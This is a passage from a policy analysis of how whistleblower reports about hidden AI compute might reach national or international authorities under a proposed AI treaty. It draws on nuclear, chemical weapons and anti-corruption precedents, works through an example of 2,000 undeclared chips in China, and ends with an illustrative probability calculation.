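| International only | The international body receives the report and decides how to check it | The international body |

The MIRI draft is closest to the parallel route, though under a weak reading of "interoperable", reports made through its domestic channel would go only to the national authority. The RAND scheme bypasses the national authority entirely.

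The difficult part of the "national first" route is getting a copy of each report to the international body. Officials could withhold reports they disliked, so software would have to send the copy when the engineer filed the report. The copy could leave out the engineer's name and any secret technical detail, and include only a number, a date, a location and the kind of violation alleged. The engineer could keep the number and look for it on a list published by the international body. China and Russia would also have to authorise the copying by law, because otherwise the engineer might be committing the crime of disclosure abroad by using the official form.

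### Precedents from other treaties

Under standard nuclear safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then takes its own measurements. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency's analysts compare the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other material, such as open sources and information from other states. The agency can accept a state's own accounts because it can check them against other evidence.

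But these accounts are inventories, not accusations from insiders. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the nuclear treaty or the safeguards protects an informant from their own government. The IAEA has often learned about violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues, so spying has partly made up for the lack of insider reports.

Inventories would still make an AI whistleblower more useful. Krawec describes an AI equivalent in which companies list all the hardware in a data centre, though she rates it as hard to achieve soon because no international body can demand such lists. If China had to declare every large cluster, an engineer would only need to show that one was missing from the list, rather than prove what its chips were for.

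The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to have a national authority that serves as the contact point for the convention's international organisation in The Hague, but it does not make that authority a channel for whistleblowers. Inspectors may interview staff at a facility, but only with representatives of the inspected state present, which would discourage most people from revealing a crime by that state.

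The convention's main safeguard against a dishonest national authority is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote of its members. Under MIRI's consensus rule, by contrast, one member's objection is enough to prevent a visit. But as Scher notes, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so its value against a determined violator is untested.

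The UN Convention against Corruption comes closest to sending reports only through national authorities. Article 13 requires states to make their anti-corruption bodies known to the public and, where appropriate, let people report to them, including anonymously. Article 33 requires states only to consider protecting people who report. No international office receives these reports. Two other member states review each country's laws and practice, and the reviewed country decides whether to publish the full review report.

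China and Russia have both gone through the first round of reviews, which covered Article 33, but neither has a general law protecting whistleblowers. These reviews can identify a missing law, but they do not check whether anyone suppressed a particular report. If an AI treaty copied this model, other members could have a good description of China's reporting office without knowing what reports it had received.

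The European Union has the best working example of a direct reporting channel. Reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models can report violations of EU law anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office should confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office's other two complaint routes require people to identify themselves, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

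The tool opened in November 2025, but EU protection against retaliation did not cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. National authorities still matter because they share enforcement with the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

This works partly because EU members have accepted common institutions and courts with power over them, while China and Russia have accepted nothing similar. The tool's description does not limit it to people in Europe, so an engineer in Hangzhou whose employer offered a model in Europe could perhaps use it today. But the engineer would still be disclosing abroad, and the AI Office could act only on a breach of EU law.

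### The case for using national authorities

The main argument for sending reports through national authorities is that China and Russia might accept it, and even an excellent international channel is useless in a country that refuses to sign the treaty. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer checks through domestic institutions, which help them keep secrets.

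Beijing would also have some reason to suspect that a direct channel was a way to recruit spies. Cleary Gottlieb describes bills in the US Congress that would pay people, including foreigners, for tips about illegal exports of AI chips. The bills' sponsors are targeting smuggling to China. Even Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards in their treaty might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

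National staff could also handle secrets that a state would never show to foreigners. An engineer's evidence might reveal a model's design, the location of a military data centre or a weakness in its security. Officials with clearance could examine all of it and tell other treaty members only what they needed to know, such as the number of chips and when the cluster closed.

Reporting at home has a great advantage for the engineer because it is legal, or at least easier to make legal. China's public line for AI complaints cannot safely take state secrets, so the treaty authority would need explicit permission to receive them. The treaty could instead legalise direct reports to the international body. But if prosecutors argued that the engineer had revealed more than the exemption allowed, the engineer would have to fight the charge in criminal courts that convict nearly every defendant.

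A national authority can also investigate faster than foreign inspectors, who would need approval, visas and probably interpreters. It can ask the power company for bills, question the laboratory's director and send police to a building the same day. Beijing has overcome local concealment this way before. During its campaign against air pollution, some local governments under-reported emissions until it sent its own inspection teams.

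Supporters can also point to China's civil nuclear industry. Its regulators are part of a Party-led government, yet they have worked with IAEA inspectors for decades. This is decent evidence that an authority without political independence can be competent and keep routine commitments, but weaker evidence of how it would handle hidden sites. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civil facilities to offer for safeguards, so the IAEA has never had to establish that China has no undeclared nuclear material. An AI treaty body would have to establish almost the same thing about China's chips.

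### The critics' argument, and what can be said in reply

The argument against the national route has five premises:

1. National authorities in China and Russia answer to the national leadership.
2. They will bury reports that embarrass it.
3. Engineers know this, so they will stay silent.
4. Other treaty members cannot distinguish a buried report from one that nobody wrote.
5. A report that does arrive mainly warns the state to hide the evidence.

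If all five are true, the national route is worse than having no channel, because it reassures other members and exposes the engineer.

An authority handling reports of a hidden violation mainly needs to be independent of the laboratory and of the city that wants the laboratory to succeed. A central office with its own inspectors and no duty to promote the AI industry could be, though it would still answer to the national leadership, as China's discipline inspectors and Russia's prosecutors already do. Other treaty members could check some of this themselves. Harack and colleagues mention arrangements in which an international organisation certifies how well a state has put common standards into domestic law, as happens in civil aviation.

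Whether the authority would suppress a report depends on who is to blame. If a company had deceived the leadership, the leadership would have good reason to investigate but much less reason to tell foreigners. In January 2020, China's leadership was slow to warn even its own public about the outbreak in Wuhan. Officials may therefore be most likely to respond to a hidden AI violation by closing the computing cluster, punishing the director and informing nobody abroad.

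A quiet correction would achieve much of what the treaty was for, but other members would not learn how the chips had escaped monitoring or whether the same company had more of them. The treaty could encourage openness by treating self-reported violations more leniently than those discovered by others. But a government caught in a violation it had ordered could then blame a rogue laboratory and ask for the same leniency.

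People are less likely to report through a channel they think is useless or dangerous. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in at least 40% of their cases. But critics overstate this when they assume that nobody would report. Chinese discipline inspectors receive hundreds of thousands of accusations a year, from people who presumably know whom the inspectors serve. An engineer reporting a breach of a treaty with the United States might be much more cautious than those people, though.

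Regular private visits would probably be safer than either a domestic office or a secret message abroad if the state cooperates honestly. But a government planning to order a violation would be reluctant to agree to the visits, or would make sure that the people involved never went.

The international body could partly test whether reports were disappearing. With the state's agreement, volunteers could file realistic but false reports, and the body could count how many reached it and how quickly. These tests would be good at exposing lazy clerks and local officials who protected companies. They would reveal little about violations that the leadership had ordered, because the authority could forward every test report and still block the real one when told to. Automatically copying every report to the international body is a better safeguard, as long as the state cannot interfere with the software.

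Reporting through national authorities could warn the state, and copies of the report would not remove that danger. Russia's doping laboratory destroyed samples before inspectors arrived. Two thousand AI chips would fit in about 250 servers, which workers could load onto a few lorries. In the MIRI draft, a state has 24 hours to open a site after the council calls for an inspection, and officials from another member may search vehicles leaving the site during that time. But the council would have debated the matter with the suspected state present before calling for the inspection.

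The critics have the stronger argument on almost every point when the leadership ordered the violation. Their case is weaker when the violation was hidden from the leadership, because they treat the leaders and the people who deceived them as a single actor.

### An example with 2,000 undeclared chips

Suppose an engineer in China discovers 2,000 H100s at a former factory in a provincial capital, which a company has not declared to the treaty authority. That is 125 times the number the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for training, the cluster would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks.

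The cluster would probably draw around three megawatts of electricity. An ordinary factory might use as much, so satellites and power records might not reveal it. But many people would know that it existed. Baker and colleagues' list of people who might know about an undeclared computing site includes builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance and procurement, as well as AI researchers. This makes the engineer somewhat harder to identify if the report includes only details that many of these people could have seen.

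In one version of the story, the company hid the cluster from Beijing with help from a city official who wanted the investment. In the other, a central ministry ordered the company to build the cluster and leave it off the declaration.

| Route | Hidden violation | Ordered violation |
|---|---|---|
| National only | Central officials may close the cluster, but other members may never hear of it | Officials bury the report and look for its author |
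| National first, with a copy | Central officials have a deadline, and other members learn that there was a report | Other members learn of the allegation, but the state has time to move the chips |
| Parallel | The engineer can start at home and go abroad if nothing happens | The engineer can go directly abroad, if they realise who gave the order |
| International only | The international body probably asks Beijing, which has reason to help | The body learns of the cluster, but may be unable to inspect it |

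In the hidden version, the company could finish its illegal training run in the 15 days that a Chinese petition office has just to forward a complaint. A treaty authority would need much faster rules. Under the MIRI draft, a state whose compliance another member questions must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the same five-day limit applied to the engineer's report, and the run started on the day of filing, the company would have completed about a third of the run by the deadline.

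The national-only route could also fail in the hidden version if the national authority sent the report to the city for checking, because the official who had helped the company would be among the first to read it. Automatically sending a copy abroad would not prevent this, but it would give Beijing a reason to send its own people to check, since foreigners would be waiting for an answer.

In the ordered version, the parallel route looks best in the table because it lets the engineer avoid the authority, but the engineer may not know that the ministry was acting for the leadership. An engineer who wrongly thinks the city is hiding the cluster from Beijing will report it to the people who ordered it. Filing with both offices at once would get the information out but also alert the state. The engineer could report abroad first and at home a few days later, but would then take the legal risk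 even in the hidden version, where it might be unnecessary.

A direct report about a violation the government had ordered would give other members the factory's address and the number of chips in it. Their intelligence agencies could look for unusual cooling equipment or trace who had bought the servers. The members might then be confident enough to impose sanctions without an inspection. But under the unfiltered-sharing clause in the MIRI draft, the Chinese government would also receive the report, and might empty the factory before anyone else could examine it.

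### What silence proves

Most of the time no report would arrive, and other treaty members would have to decide whether China was complying or its channel was not working. How much the lack of reports should reassure them depends on how often the channel would produce a report if China violated the treaty. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that other members think there is a 20% chance that a state has an undeclared cluster, and that nobody files false reports. Out of 100 such states, 20 would have one. A channel that passed on 60% of violations would reveal 12 of these clusters and miss eight. It would report nothing about 88 states, the eight with a missed cluster and the 80 with none. Members who receive no report should therefore lower their estimate from 20% to eight in 88, or about 9%.

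If the channel passed on only 2% of violations, it would miss 19.6 of the 20 clusters on average. After receiving no report, the other members' suspicion would be 19.6 out of 99.6, or 19.7%, so they would have learned almost nothing. In general, if the initial suspicion is *p* and the channel passes on a share *r* of violations, suspicion after no report is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

| Share of violations passed on | Suspicion before silence | Suspicion after silence |
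|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 14.9% |
| 2% | 20% | 19.7% |

A violation is passed on only if somebody with a conscience knows about it, that person dares to report it, and the authority forwards the report. If the chances of these were 90%, 75% and 90%, the channel would pass on about 61% of violations. For an ordered violation, they might be 90%, 10% and 20%, which gives about 2%. Better software would improve only the last figure. A treaty that guaranteed copies of reports but did nothing about engineers' fear of prison would therefore still reveal fewer than one in ten ordered violations.

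A single state could also be suspected of both kinds of violation. The 20% suspicion might consist of 15% for a hidden violation and 5% for an ordered one. If the national channel passed on reports of 60% of hidden violations and 2% of ordered ones, silence would reduce the total suspicion to 12%, and the ordered violation's share of it would rise from 25% to 45%. As a domestic channel gets better at catching rogue companies, a larger share of the doubt that remains after silence concerns the government itself, and more years of silence would do little to reduce that doubt.

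A government that complies also benefits when foreigners trust its reporting channel. If China were complying fully but foreigners believed its channel would pass on only 2% of violations, a clean record would do little to reassure them. Convincing them that the figure was 60% would cut their suspicion by more than half. A compliant state therefore has a selfish reason to accept automatic copies or private visits, even though it would expect them to reveal no violations.
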